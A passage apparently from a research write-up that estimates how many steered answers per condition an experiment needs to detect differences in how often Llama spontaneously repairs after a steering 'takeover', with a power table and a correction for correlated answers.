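independent answers in each condition. Llama's recovery rate of 3.8% is a rough guide to how often repairs occur, although it is a share of all steered answers and not only of takeovers.

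| Comparison | Needed per condition |
|---|---|
| Repairs after 3.8% and 1.9% of takeovers | about 1,200 takeovers |
| Repairs after 14.8% and 7.4% of takeovers | about 280 takeovers |
| "Yes" to a direct question in 50% and 20% of answers | about 36 answers |

The 14.8% in the second row is Llama's recovery rate when the prompt included an instruction to get back on track. With that instruction, the experiment takes much less compute, but the repairs are no longer spontaneous.

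These figures assume that answers are independent, but answers produced with the same words tend to be alike. If each set of words supplied 20 takeovers per condition, with a correlation of 0.05 between them, the experimenter would need 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, times as many takeovers. For the first row, that is about 2,340 per condition. If half of the answers were takeovers, the experimenter would need 4,680 answers per condition, slightly fewer than the 4,877 that McKenzie and colleagues collected from Llama alone.
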